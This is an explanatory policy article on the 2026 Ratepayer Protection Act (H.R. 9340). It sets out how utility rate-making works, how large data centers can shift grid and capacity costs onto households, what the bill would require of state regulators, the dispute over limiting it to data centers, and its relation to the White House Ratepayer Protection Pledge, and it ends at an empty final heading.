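# The Ratepayer Protection Act: the 2026 bipartisan bill on data centers and household electricity bills

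## How electricity bills are set and how data centers can affect them

The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) is a bill in the US Congress about who pays for the power plants and grid equipment that new data centers need. Data centers are warehouses of computer servers that run internet services and artificial intelligence. Representatives Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, lead the bill, which was introduced in the House in June 2026. It would require state regulators to consider charging large new data centers for the upgrades they cause, but would not require them to impose the charges. The House passed it on September 16 by 417 votes to 3 (ABC News, *Republicans tee up bill on data centers*, 2026). A Senate Democrat blocked it the next day, and Senate Democrats blocked it again on September 30, which Sivak and Merino (2026), in *Dems deny GOP a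 midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*, described as denying Republicans a midterm win. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, asked whether the bill would lower ordinary people's electricity bills or mainly let vulnerable incumbents look active.

A data center's effect on a household's electricity bill depends partly on how the bill is set, because the cost of serving the data center can reach the bill in more than one way.

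### How a commission sets rates

Most American households get their electricity over wires owned by a single local utility. Because they cannot switch to another utility's wires, a state utility commission approves the rates the utility charges. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives generally set their own rates. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility for electricity, but in this debate the word mostly means households and small businesses.

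When a utility under the commission's authority wants to change its rates, it files a rate case. It opens its books, the commission's staff and other parties such as a consumer advocate or a group of factories challenge the figures, and the commission decides how much money the utility may collect in a year:

Yearly revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

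The rate base is the value of the plants, lines and other equipment that the utility has paid for and not yet written off. The allowed return covers interest on the utility's debt and a profit for its shareholders. If the rate base is $5 billion and the allowed return is 7 percent, customers pay $350 million a year on top of the running costs. The utility usually charges customers for fuel without a markup. Its profit therefore grows with what it builds, so it has a reason to welcome customers who need many new plants and lines.

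The next step, cost allocation, divides the approved total among classes of customers, usually residential, commercial and industrial. Analysts sort the costs by what causes them. The cost of meters and billing depends on the number of customers, and the cost of fuel depends on the amount of energy used. Power plants and high-voltage lines have to be large enough for the busiest hours of the year, so analysts assign much of their cost according to each class's demand in those hours. There is no single correct method. One commission may use the single highest hour, while another may use the average of twelve monthly peaks or give some weight to total energy use. Data centers use power at a fairly even rate day and night, so they tend to be assigned less of the cost under a method that counts only peak demand than under one that also counts energy use.

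Finally, the commission turns each class's share into prices. A household typically pays a fixed monthly charge plus a price per kilowatt-hour. Large customers also pay a demand charge, which depends on the highest power they draw. In August 2026, residential customers paid an average of 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour, commercial customers 14.47 cents and industrial customers 9.64 cents, according to the *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency. A factory takes power at high voltage and makes little use of the neighborhood network of poles and transformers, so the gap alone is not evidence that households subsidize industry.

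### What changes when a data center connects

In a speech for the bill, Castor warned that a large data center can require new power plants, transmission lines and local transformers, and that the utility can pass the cost on to everyone. Whether other customers pay depends on how much new equipment the data center needs and how the commission allocates the cost.

A hypothetical utility's customers draw 4,000 megawatts at the peak, half of it in homes. Its plants and lines cost $400 million a year, and the commission divides that cost among customers according to their share of peak demand. A data center then connects and adds 1,000 megawatts to the peak.

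| Situation | Yearly cost of plants and lines | Households pay | Data center pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $400 million | $200 million | none |
| New equipment costs $200 million a year; everyone shares the total | $600 million | $240 million | $120 million |
| Same equipment; data center pays its incremental cost | $600 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Spare capacity, so new equipment costs only $50 million a year; everyone shares the total | $450 million | $180 million | $90 million |
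| Data center leaves, with the $200 million a year still owed | $600 million | $300 million | none |

Incremental cost is the added cost of serving one new customer, as distinct from a share of the whole system's cost. In the second row, the data center pays the same rate per megawatt as everyone else, but households still lose $40 million a year because the new equipment costs more than the old. In the fourth row, the same rule saves them $20 million because the system had spare capacity and the data center took over part of a bill that households were already paying. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found this effect in practice, with data centers lowering average retail prices in recent years by spreading fixed costs. Charging the data center exactly its incremental cost would leave household bills unchanged in both rows. A commission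 that also wanted to keep the saving could charge the data center its incremental cost or its ordinary share, whichever is larger.

The last row shows a stranded cost, the unpaid cost of equipment built for a customer who leaves or uses less power than planned. A utility may recover the price of a gas plant or a transmission line over thirty years or more. If the data center closes after five years, or never grows to the size its owner forecast, the other customers pay the remaining cost, minus whatever the utility can earn by selling the spare power.

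Utilities try to guard against both problems with a large-load tariff, a set of special rates and contract terms for very large users. It may require a contract of ten years or more, a minimum monthly payment regardless of use, a deposit or other collateral, and a fee for leaving early. According to Castor, a Virginia tariff makes data centers cover 85 percent of the cost of new transmission and distribution capacity. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that more states are adopting these tariffs.

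### Where the power comes from

In the example, one company owns both the wires and the power plants, as is still the case in much of the country, including most of the Southeast. The plants are part of the utility's rate base, and the commission reviews their cost along with the utility's other costs. A new plant built for a data center is a separate item in the rate base with an identifiable cost and owner, so the commission can in principle assign its cost to the data center.

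Other states, including Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, separated the two businesses, mostly around 2000. In these states, the local utility owns the wires and delivers power that independent companies generate. The utility, or a competing retail supplier, buys that power in a regional wholesale market and passes the cost on to its customers. A household's bill has a delivery part, which the state commission sets, and a supply part, which depends on the wholesale price.

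Regional markets do not match this division exactly. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to northern Illinois, includes Virginia and West Virginia, where the main utilities still own power plants. EIA tracks prices in six regional markets and peak demand on large systems outside them, such as Southern Company's in the Southeast. Representative Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, had this variety in mind when he objected to uniform federal planning rules at a hearing covered in *Lawmakers agree the data center boom shouldn't hurt ratepayers* (Portuondo, 2026).

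PJM and some other regions also run a capacity market, an auction in which the grid operator pays power plants to be available in future years. The operator forecasts peak demand for a coming year and adds a safety margin. Plant owners offer their capacity at a price, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. It pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer it accepted. The operator bills the cost to utilities and retailers, roughly by their customers' share of peak demand, and they recover it from those customers.

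Data centers can therefore raise household bills through the capacity market, even when the increase isn't tied to a particular plant or power line. Suppose a region buys 100,000 megawatts at $100 per megawatt per day, or $3.65 billion a year. The forecast then adds 5,000 megawatts of data centers, and the operator has to accept more expensive offers, which set the price for all capacity at $200. The data centers pay $365 million a year for their own capacity. The existing customers' cost doubles to $7.3 billion, most of it for plants that were already running, before anything new is built. The high price is meant to attract new plants, which should eventually bring it down, but customers pay it in the meantime. Texas has no capacity market; its generators earn their money from selling energy and related services, so scarcity there raises energy prices instead.

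### Which government regulates what

Since 1935 the Federal Power Act has divided electricity regulation between the states and the federal government. State commissions set retail rates, the prices that homes and businesses pay, and oversee local distribution. For the most part, states also decide which power plants their utilities build. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which are sales of power to a company that will resell it. FERC's authority covers the rules of PJM's capacity auction. Most of Texas is an exception because its grid barely connects with those of other states, so FERC has little authority over its rates.

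Household bills reflect both federal and state decisions. If FERC has approved a transmission or wholesale charge, a state commission generally must let the utility recover it. The commission has wide power to decide how the charge is divided between households and data centers in its state, but very little power over the size of the costs from the regional market, some of which may stem from data centers in another state.

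H.R. 9340 works through the state commissions. A rival Senate bill would act through FERC and cover only transmission, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*.

### How much power data centers use

Data centers now use about 4.5 percent of US electricity and should account for more than 40 percent of the growth in demand over the next five years, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall 2026). That article is based on the nearest thing to an official forecast, the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Department of Energy lab. Starting from planned shipments of computer equipment, the report estimates that the share could reach 11.8 percent by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. *Powering Intelligence 2026*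 (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund, puts the share at 4 to 5 percent today and 9 to 17 percent in 2030, based on data center capacity in operation, under construction and announced.

Even current data center electricity use is uncertain. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates that US data centers use 256 billion kilowatt-hours, or 6 percent of the US total, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*. Applying the 4.5 percent share to EIA's figure for national sales gives about 185 billion. EIA has no complete count. In March 2026, it launched voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area, asking 196 companies to report on at least one data center each (EIA 2026).

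These shares matter because electricity demand was nearly flat before the boom, growing by an average of 0.2 percent a year between 2010 and 2019, according to EUCI's *Electric prices jump 9% year over year*, an energy trade article. EIA's September *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that total sales will rise almost 2 percent in 2026, to 4,135 billion kilowatt-hours. The commercial sector, which includes most data centers, accounts for 63 percent of the increase. Such forecasts can change quickly. Texas has paused connecting new data centers while it audits proposed projects, and EIA's September forecast of 2027 sales for the region that includes Texas was 4.7 percent lower than its August forecast.

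A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses about as much electricity in a year as 80,000 average homes. The bill's standard would start to apply at 100 megawatts.

### What households pay, and whether bills rose 18 percent

The average residential price was 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, 3.4 percent higher than a year earlier. EIA calculates it by dividing the revenue from household sales by the kilowatt-hours sold, so it includes fixed monthly charges. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices for the consumer price index, and its *Average Price* (2026) shows a similar rise, from 18.9 cents in July 2025 to 19.7 cents in July 2026. Neither series separates the cost of data centers from that of fuel, storm repairs or the replacement of old lines.

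Castor made a much larger claim in July 2026, telling a House committee that electric bills were up "on average over 18%" in the past year and a half. Castor gave no source for the number, and if it refers to prices, it does not fit EIA's data. The yearly average price, which evens out the seasons, was 16.5 cents in 2024 and 17.2 cents in 2025, and EIA forecasts 18.2 cents for 2026, a rise of about 10 percent over two years. The increase over eighteen months is similar. According to EUCI, the February 2026 price of 17.65 cents was 7.4 percent above the year before, which implies about 16.4 cents in February 2025. From then to August 2026, the increase is between 10 and 11 percent.

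Starting from a different month supports Castor's claim somewhat better. The price per kilowatt-hour tends to dip in winter, and it was 15.94 cents in January 2025, according to *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Residential Sector*, a copy of EIA's series on the data site YCharts. The August 2026 price is about 14 percent higher. An 18 percent increase would have required a price of 18.8 cents, and part of that increase would still have been seasonal.

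Castor was talking about bills, though, and a bill is price times use. Electricity sales to households were 7.9 percent higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, in a month when 45 states had more need for air conditioning. Combined with the 3.4 percent price increase, this means households spent between 11 and 12 percent more on electricity than in August 2025, mostly because they used more. EIA's May *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that the average monthly summer bill in the Pacific states would rise from $164 to $173, although the price would rise by only 1.1 percent. Some households certainly saw increases of 18 percent or more. In Georgia, the average price across all types of customer rose 17.3 percent in a year, while in Connecticut it fell 18.2 percent. The evidence better supports a figure of about 10 percent for the national price that households pay.

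## What the bill would require, and the dispute over covering only data centers

H.R. 9340 would add one paragraph to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), a federal law that includes a list of must-consider standards for state regulators. A state has to examine each standard in a formal proceeding but may then decline to adopt it. The new standard concerns what utilities charge a "large-load customer." In the version that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved in July 2026, the term means a new data center site with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more.

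The bill's standard would bind a utility only in a state that chose to adopt it. The bill is easy to mistake for a mandate because its wording is that rates "shall" recover certain costs and utilities "shall" require certain guarantees.

### What a data center would pay for

The July text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has clauses on cost recovery and financial guarantees. Under the cost-recovery clause, a large-load customer's rate would have to cover the "full, incremental cost" of new or expanded power plants, transmission lines and local distribution equipment, as long as the work is "necessary to serve" that customer. In the earlier example, the data center would pay the whole $200 million a year for its new equipment, and household bills would not change.

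The clause is less clear about a utility with spare capacity, where a data center's incremental cost can be lower than its ordinary share of the utility's costs. The clause is most naturally read as setting a minimum, since it doesn't stop a commission from also charging the data center for existing plants and lines. But a data center company might argue that it owes only the incremental cost, and households would then lose the saving from sharing the cost of those plants and lines.

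The costs assigned to a data center would also depend on how regulators interpret the word "necessary." Suppose a utility plans to replace an aging power line in 2032, but a data center's arrival moves the work up to 2028 and requires a bigger line. The data center caused the earlier date and the extra size, but the utility would have bought most of the line anyway. Or suppose one data center requires an entire new substation, and a second connects to it a year later without requiring any upgrade. The bill has no formula for dividing such costs, so each commission would have to work one out.

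The same clause applies if the customer ends its contract or otherwise stops buying power, which is how the bill addresses stranded costs. It does not specifically mention a data center that remains a customer but uses much less power than its owner forecast. A rate that recovers the full cost would still have to account for that case, probably through a minimum monthly payment.

A utility can fail to recover a cost even with a rate designed to do so, for instance if the customer goes bankrupt. The bill therefore requires the utility to obtain "financial assurances or contributions" from the customer before making an upgrade. An assurance could be a bank's letter of credit, a deposit or a guarantee from a parent company. A contribution is money toward the construction.

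Utilities have a reason to prefer assurances to contributions. Regulators normally leave equipment out of the rate base if a customer has paid for it upfront, so the utility earns no return on it. If the data center provides an assurance instead, the utility pays for the equipment, adds it to the rate base and earns a profit while the data center pays over time. Other customers are safer with a contribution, because an assurance protects them only if the company behind it can pay. The bill allows either, and it doesn't set a minimum credit rating or specify how long an assurance must last. The length matters if a power plant takes thirty years to pay off and the data center's contract runs for fifteen.

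### Which contracts count

The standard would apply to customers who request or sign an agreement to buy electricity on or after the day the bill becomes law. It would not cover a data center already running under an older contract. Since either step is enough, it would cover a developer who asked for power before that day but signed afterward, so developers close to signing would have a reason to sign before the bill becomes law.

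A state could adopt the standard as late as two years after the bill becomes law. A data center that signs a contract in between meets the definition of a large-load customer, but it owes nothing extra until the state adopts the standard. The contract and state law would determine whether the commission could then change the terms.

### The timetable and who must follow it

Each state commission would have one year to begin considering the standard or set a hearing date, and two years to decide. If the bill became law in January 2027, decisions would be due by January 2029. The commission would have to decide separately for each utility whose rates it sets. If it missed the deadline, PURPA would require it to consider the standard in the first rate case the utility began more than three years after the bill became law.

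City-owned utilities and cooperatives that set their own rates would have to consider the standard themselves. The American Public Power Association, which represents about 2,000 community-owned utilities, objected to this in an April letter included in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2026). The association supported the bill's goal but wrote that utilities around the country had already set rates and terms for data centers, and that a federal duty to consider doing so would at best duplicate this work and at worst slow it down. It preferred the approach of another bill, on demand forecasting, which put the duty to consider on state regulators rather than individual public power utilities. Later versions of H.R. 9340 did not adopt that approach.

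The association also pointed to Treasury rules, which the bill would not change, that restrict public power utilities from signing customized contracts longer than three years with large customers. It wanted the limit extended to twenty years. A city utility that cannot hold a data center to a long contract would have to rely more on upfront payments or collateral to meet the bill's standard.

States and utilities would do almost all of this work, so the cost to the federal government should be close to zero. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3628, State Planning for Reliability and Affordability Act* (2025) estimated that adding a different must-consider standard to PURPA would result in no federal spending.

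### Exemptions for states that have already acted

A state would not have to consider the standard for a utility if, before the bill became law, any one of these things had happened:

- The state had put the standard, or a comparable one, into effect for that utility.
- The commission had held a proceeding to consider doing so.
- The state legislature had voted on it.

A state can qualify for an exemption even if it rejected the rule. A commission that held hearings in 2025 on charging data centers for their upgrades and decided against it would have no further duty under the bill. A state would also be exempt if its legislature had voted the idea down.

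The bill does not define "comparable." A commission that had held a proceeding on deposits for large customers, without discussing who should pay for new power plants, could argue that the proceeding was comparable. A consumer advocate who wanted a new hearing would have to dispute that.

There is a reasonable case for these exemptions, since the bill asks states to consider a rule and a state that has recently considered it has done that. Congress attached the same three exemptions to standards it added to PURPA in 2005, so H.R. 9340 may just copy a familiar formula. Still, the exemptions are odd in a bill meant to change state policy, because they put no new pressure on states that have considered the rule and rejected it. The cutoff is the day the bill becomes law, so more states become exempt the longer Congress takes.

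### How the bill came to cover only data centers

The main changes between April and July were to the definition of a large-load customer, while the provisions on costs, guarantees, deadlines and exemptions hardly changed. The April 22 discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) and the House bill that Evans and Castor introduced on June 18 both covered large electricity users of every kind. The July substitute limited the definition to computing. On July 16, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (S. 5028), which has the same substance as the July substitute but orders the clauses differently.

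| Version | Customers covered | Size test | Agreement that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April discussion draft | Any non-residential customer | 100 megawatts at one site or campus, behind a single connection to the grid | A contract |
| June bill | Any non-residential customer | 100 megawatts at one site or campus | A contract or other agreement |
| July substitute | Customers who use the power mainly for computing and data storage | Same as June | Same as June |
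| Husted's S. 5028 | Same as July | Same as June | Same as June |

The June changes closed two possible loopholes. Under the April draft, the standard might not have covered a campus with two 60-megawatt grid connections or a customer who bought power without a formal contract.

The July change was much larger, adding a requirement that the facilities use electricity "primarily to operate information technology infrastructure and related systems" for data storage and computing. The June bill would have applied to any new steel mill, chip factory or refinery that was big enough, and many steel mills are large enough to qualify. Another April letter to the committee, from the Steel Manufacturers Association, said that electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel with electricity, demand 40 to 200 megawatts per mill. The industry has more than 100 mills and draws up to 10 or 11 gigawatts at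 peak, so the average mill is close to the bill's threshold.

The steel industry changed its position when the definition changed. The American Iron and Steel Institute's *AISI Letters and Government Submissions* lists a June 23 letter expressing "strong opposition" to the bill and a July 17 letter supporting the substitute. The substitute's drafting date is June 30, a week after the first letter. When the committee approved the new version, the institute's president, Kevin Dempsey, thanked the committee's leaders for "hearing our concerns" in *AISI Commends House Energy and Commerce Committee Passage of Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). The Industrial Energy Consumers of America, which represents manufacturers, also endorsed the change.

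Google and Microsoft had endorsed the broader bill in June, and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, had said it supported the bill's approach, as Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. The bill was similar to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary White House agreement under which technology companies promise to pay for their own power needs.

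After the July amendment, the coalition's president, Josh Levi, complained that the committee had chosen to "single out the data center industry," according to Davidson (2026) in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*. Levi repeated that the coalition had backed the original version. In the remarks Davidson quoted, he did not ask Congress to reject the new one. Google and Microsoft had not publicly changed their positions as of July 22, the day after the committee vote.

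Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee chose the narrower definition, its members met with "the data center industry and big tech," among others, according to its chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican (*Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, 2026). The House kept that definition when it passed the bill in September.

### Should the rule depend on size or on use?

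The data center industry's objection starts from the bill's own principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it. A power line's cost depends on how much power it has to carry, where and at what times, not on what the customer does with the power. Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued in *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* that a steel mill, chip factory or refinery using 100 megawatts would put the same demand on the grid as a data center.

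If a group of factories had added the 1,000 megawatts in the earlier example, with the same new equipment and the same shared rates, households would have lost the same $40 million a year. If the aim is to protect households, it is hard to see why they should pay for a refinery's power line but not a data center's. Levi similarly argued that the narrower bill leaves ordinary people exposed to the cost of growth in other industries.

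Maldonado proposed a separate rate class for every customer of 100 megawatts or more. This would protect households from the costs of large users as a group, but it could shift costs from one large user to another. Customers in a rate class generally pay the same rates, so a data center that needed no new equipment might help pay for a refinery's new line. The June bill avoided this problem by calling for each customer to cover its own upgrades, whatever its industry.

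Dempsey replied that steelmakers had worked with their communities for decades to keep rates stable and the grid reliable. The institute also objected that the original bill would have made the costs of existing and future mills uncertain. Since that bill covered only new requests and agreements, the worry about existing mills was presumably about expansions and new contracts.

Dempsey also said the amendment would help the grid "during times of systemic stress." This probably refers to the ability of some mills to stop their furnaces when power is short. A mill that reliably shuts down in the busiest hours needs less new generating capacity than a data center that runs through them, even if each draws 150 megawatts at its own peak. But the June bill would already have accounted for this, because the mill's incremental cost is lower if serving it requires fewer upgrades. A data center that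 agreed to shut down in the same hours should get the same benefit.

The better argument for the narrow bill is that data centers are the most urgent part of the problem. They will probably account for much of the growth in US electricity demand, and Castor defended the bill as a response to "huge hyperscale data centers" that could push electricity bills up further. In its letter, the public power association cited an estimate by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the average data center's load doubled from 150 to 300 megawatts between 2023 and 2024. At 300 megawatts each, about 35 data centers would draw as much power as all the country's steel mills at their peak. Forecasts of data center demand are also uncertain, which makes stranded costs a greater worry.

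Some lawmakers may also prefer steel mills because they employ more people. The Steel Manufacturers Association counts 87,266 employees, about eight per megawatt of the industry's peak demand. In the same set of letters, AFSCME, a public employees' union, cited a New York data center that received almost $77 million in tax breaks for one permanent job. The difference in jobs might justify public support for steel mills, but it is a weak reason to provide that support through electricity rates, because households and small businesses would pay for it without a vote on the subsidy.

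The data center industry has the stronger argument in principle. But households probably lose little in practice, because data centers account for so much of the growth in electricity demand and states can still write large-load tariffs that cover every industry. The amendment also won over a strong opponent.

In *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, Davidson (2026) noted that the narrower definition might lead to lawsuits. State laws generally forbid utilities from discriminating unfairly between similar customers, so a data center could challenge a tariff that exempted a nearby factory of the same size. It would most likely challenge a state's order, since the federal bill itself imposes no charge. A state commission could lower the risk by covering all large users, or by showing that data centers in its state cost more to serve.

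Congress has singled out data centers in another bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which broadly concerns permits for energy projects. It would direct federal regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The Senate passed the bill on November 19. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reported on December 1 that Congress had approved it. The American Iron and Steel Institute had joined two letters urging its passage.

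### Cases near the edge of the definition

A commission that adopted H.R. 9340's standard word for word would soon have to decide some awkward cases.

A company could avoid the rule by splitting a large project into smaller ones. The definition adds up the facilities at "a single site or campus," so two 60-megawatt halls on the same land would count as 120 megawatts. But it refers to one customer and the facilities in its agreement, and does not mention affiliated companies. If two subsidiaries each signed a contract for 60 megawatts, each could argue that it was below the threshold. Two 90-megawatt sites a few miles apart would probably also avoid the rule, even if together they required a new power plant. The bill does not define "campus," however, so a commission might try to treat them as one.

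Landlords raise a similar problem. Many data center owners rent space to other companies, which bring their own servers. If five tenants use 30 megawatts each and the landlord buys all 150 megawatts under one contract, the landlord seems to be a large-load customer, since the definition depends on how the electricity is used and not on who owns the computers. If each tenant has its own contract with the utility, none comes close to 100 megawatts. A landlord with a single contract that meters the power and sells it to tenants could also argue that the standard does not apply to it, because PURPA defines an electric consumer as someone who buys electricity for purposes other than resale.

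A cryptocurrency mine of 100 megawatts or more would almost certainly qualify, because it uses nearly all its electricity to run and cool the computers that keep a digital currency's records secure. Its owner could argue that the definition also mentions data storage and that a mine stores little data, but a commission would be unlikely to read the definition so narrowly. The charge might still be small, because many mines can shut down quickly when power is scarce, and a mine that committed to do so might need few upgrades. A factory that makes computer chips would fall outside the definition because it uses its electricity mainly for manufacturing.

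Data centers that generate some of their own power are harder to classify. Suppose a site needs 300 megawatts and gets 250 from its own gas plant. The size test is based on the site's peak demand, not the amount it buys, so the site appears to meet the threshold even though it normally takes only 50 megawatts from the utility. How much it would owe depends on whether the utility must also be able to supply the other 250 when the gas plant breaks down. If so, that backup capacity could be the most expensive part of serving the site.

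Expansions may be the most common difficult case. An 80-megawatt data center with an old contract might add a building that needs another 40 megawatts. If the owner signs a new contract for the entire site, the total is 120 megawatts and the standard applies. If the new contract covers only the new building, the owner could argue that only the 40 megawatts count. A commission could answer that the bill measures demand "in the aggregate" at the site, so the total is still 120. But if the original contract already allowed the data center to grow to 300 megawatts, the owner might never need a new agreement, and the standard would not apply to the expansion, however much new equipment it required.

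## The case for the bill

Supporters of H.R. 9340 in both parties argue that whoever causes a cost should pay it. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction* (2026), Guthrie said he wanted the costs of grid upgrades "appropriately paid for according to demand." Castor told the committee it was unfair for ordinary people to have to pay for the energy infrastructure of "the wealthiest companies in the world."

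### Why data centers should pay their own way

Regulators already try to follow this principle when they divide costs among classes of customers, but within a class they mostly charge average rates. That does little harm when a family moves into a new house, because one house hardly affects the cost of the grid. A large data center, however, can require expensive new equipment, and average rates then spread much of the extra cost over everyone else. Supporters can therefore say that they want to correct an averaging method that suits small customers, not ask data centers for a special contribution.

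Supporters of the bill accept that everyone gains from data centers. Guthrie said that "all of society" would feel the benefits, and Husted told the Senate that data centers support "almost every aspect of modern life," according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). One objection to the bill is that everyone should therefore help pay for them, but an electricity bill is a poor way to collect the money. A retired couple with electric heating would contribute more than a neighbor who heats with gas and uses AI all day. If the data center pays, its owner can include the cost in the price of its services, and the people who use them most will pay the most.

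The principle also gives developers a reason to keep costs down. A developer who has to pay for a new substation has more reason to look for a site where the grid has spare capacity, or to offer to use less power in the busiest hours, than one who expects other customers to cover most of the cost.

### Public consent to data centers

The bill's Republican supporters want more data centers, and they usually describe the bill as part of a race with China to lead in AI. Rep. Gabe Evans said in his office's *Congressman Gabe Evans Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Americans* (2026) that the country "must build the energy infrastructure" for AI but that Colorado families should not have to cover the cost. On the Senate floor on September 17, Husted warned that if people believe every new data center raises their bills, "communities will reject plans, construction will slow and China will gain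 ground."

Data centers already faced plenty of local opposition. In June, Quartz reported that lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills to pause data center construction. Castor said at least 20 Florida counties and municipalities had passed or discussed a pause. Castor thought Republicans were willing to work on the issue because of "populist anger," since voters of every party were wary of paying more for electricity.

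It is less clear how much of this opposition a fair electricity rate would remove. People also object to data centers because of their water use, noise and land use, which the bill does not address. A household whose bill rises because of fuel or storm repairs may still blame a nearby data center. Husted's argument is stronger as a claim that fair rates are necessary for public support, since companies are unlikely to keep that support if their neighbors are visibly paying for their power plants.

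### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Supporters say the bill would write parts of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law. President Trump announced the Pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, according to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers* (2026).

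The text of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five promises, and the bill's standard covers some of them.

| What companies promise | What the bill's standard would do |
|---|---|
| Build, bring or buy new power supply and pay its full cost, adding extra capacity for the public where possible | Charge the data center for power plants that the utility needs to serve it, but not require it to bring new supply or add extra |
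| Pay for the new lines and other delivery equipment they need | The same |
| Negotiate separate rates, and pay for the power and equipment whether or not they use the electricity | Cover a customer who leaves or stops buying power, but less clearly one who uses less than planned |
| Hire and train local workers | Nothing |
| Help keep the grid reliable, making backup generators available during shortages when possible | Nothing |

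The American Public Power Association singled out the first three promises as helping to protect other ratepayers. The bill sensibly leaves out the fourth, because utility regulators have little say over whom a data center hires. Leaving out the fifth matters more, because running backup generators when demand is highest could reduce the number of new power plants a region needs.

The bill also goes beyond the Pledge by requiring financial guarantees before construction starts. In a state that adopted the standard, it would cover companies that did not sign the Pledge.

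In late July, Trump announced more than 200 additional signatories at the headquarters of the Environmental Protection Agency. They included large utilities such as American Electric Power, NextEra, Duke and Southern, according to Latitude Media. By September the total was over 300. The American Public Power Association also signed, although in April it had objected to the bill's duty on public power utilities. Twenty-three governors signed, all of them Republicans. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, signed, but the state's governor did not.

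The signatories deliver about 80 percent of the power that American homes and businesses use, according to the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). That figure measures participation by utilities, not how many data centers are paying their full costs.

The Pledge has no penalties, deadlines or auditor, and it does not define "full cost." The governors promise to carry out its principles only "to the greatest extent possible." At the March signing, one speaker told Trump that the companies were making themselves "accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people," according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). A household could not use this political accountability to challenge a rate increase.

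On its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* web page, the White House responds to doubts about enforcement by arguing that regulators, buyers and sellers of electricity together set the price, and that all of them have now made commitments. But the state officials who signed are governors, who do not set electricity rates. In Georgia and Louisiana, whose governors both signed, voters elect the utility commissioners separately.

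This weakness is one of the better arguments for the bill. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) noted that the Pledge included no specific new policies to help companies finance or build energy projects, and that much of the work would fall to state and local regulators. The bill would tell those regulators to consider adopting its standard. If a commission adopted it, the utility would have an enforceable rate and collateral it could keep, regardless of what the company had promised the president.

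### Why leave the decision to the states

State commissions already set retail rates, so they have the staff, the utilities' financial records and the legal power to decide what a data center pays. In its June statement, the House Energy and Commerce Committee described the bill as "preserving local decision making" for this reason.

A single detailed rule would also fit some states badly. Georgia's commission can make a data center pay for its utility's new gas plant. In Ohio, where the local utility owns only the wires, a data center tariff has to focus mainly on the cost of those wires.

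States have also tried measures beyond charging for upgrades. Castor cited Minnesota, which makes data centers pay into a fund for energy conservation and home weatherization, and Kansas, which rewards data centers for using less power at peak times. She said the bill would still allow and even encourage such measures.

These differences are a good reason to let states choose how to protect households, but a weaker reason to let them choose whether to. Congress could set a minimum level of protection and leave the method to each state.

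Supporters can answer that even an optional standard would be useful. Representative Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee's energy subcommittee, has said that numerous states already have large-load tariffs for data centers. In June, he said that the bill would create a "baseline standard." A commission that has never dealt with a large data center could start from the federal text rather than from scratch.

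Consumer advocates might gain the most. Utilities and data center companies can negotiate a contract, and a small advocate's office may hear about it only when the utility asks the commission for approval. Under PURPA, the commission would have to announce a proceeding on the standard and hold a hearing in which the utility's customers could take part. If it declined to adopt the standard, it would have to publish its reasons. An advocate could use the hearing to ask who now pays for the upgrades a data center needs, and could cite a poorly reasoned refusal in the next rate case.

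The benefit would be smaller in states that have already acted. Howland reported that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change already underway. The main gain would have to come from states that have not yet considered the question, if their commissions took it seriously.

### A modest bill that could pass

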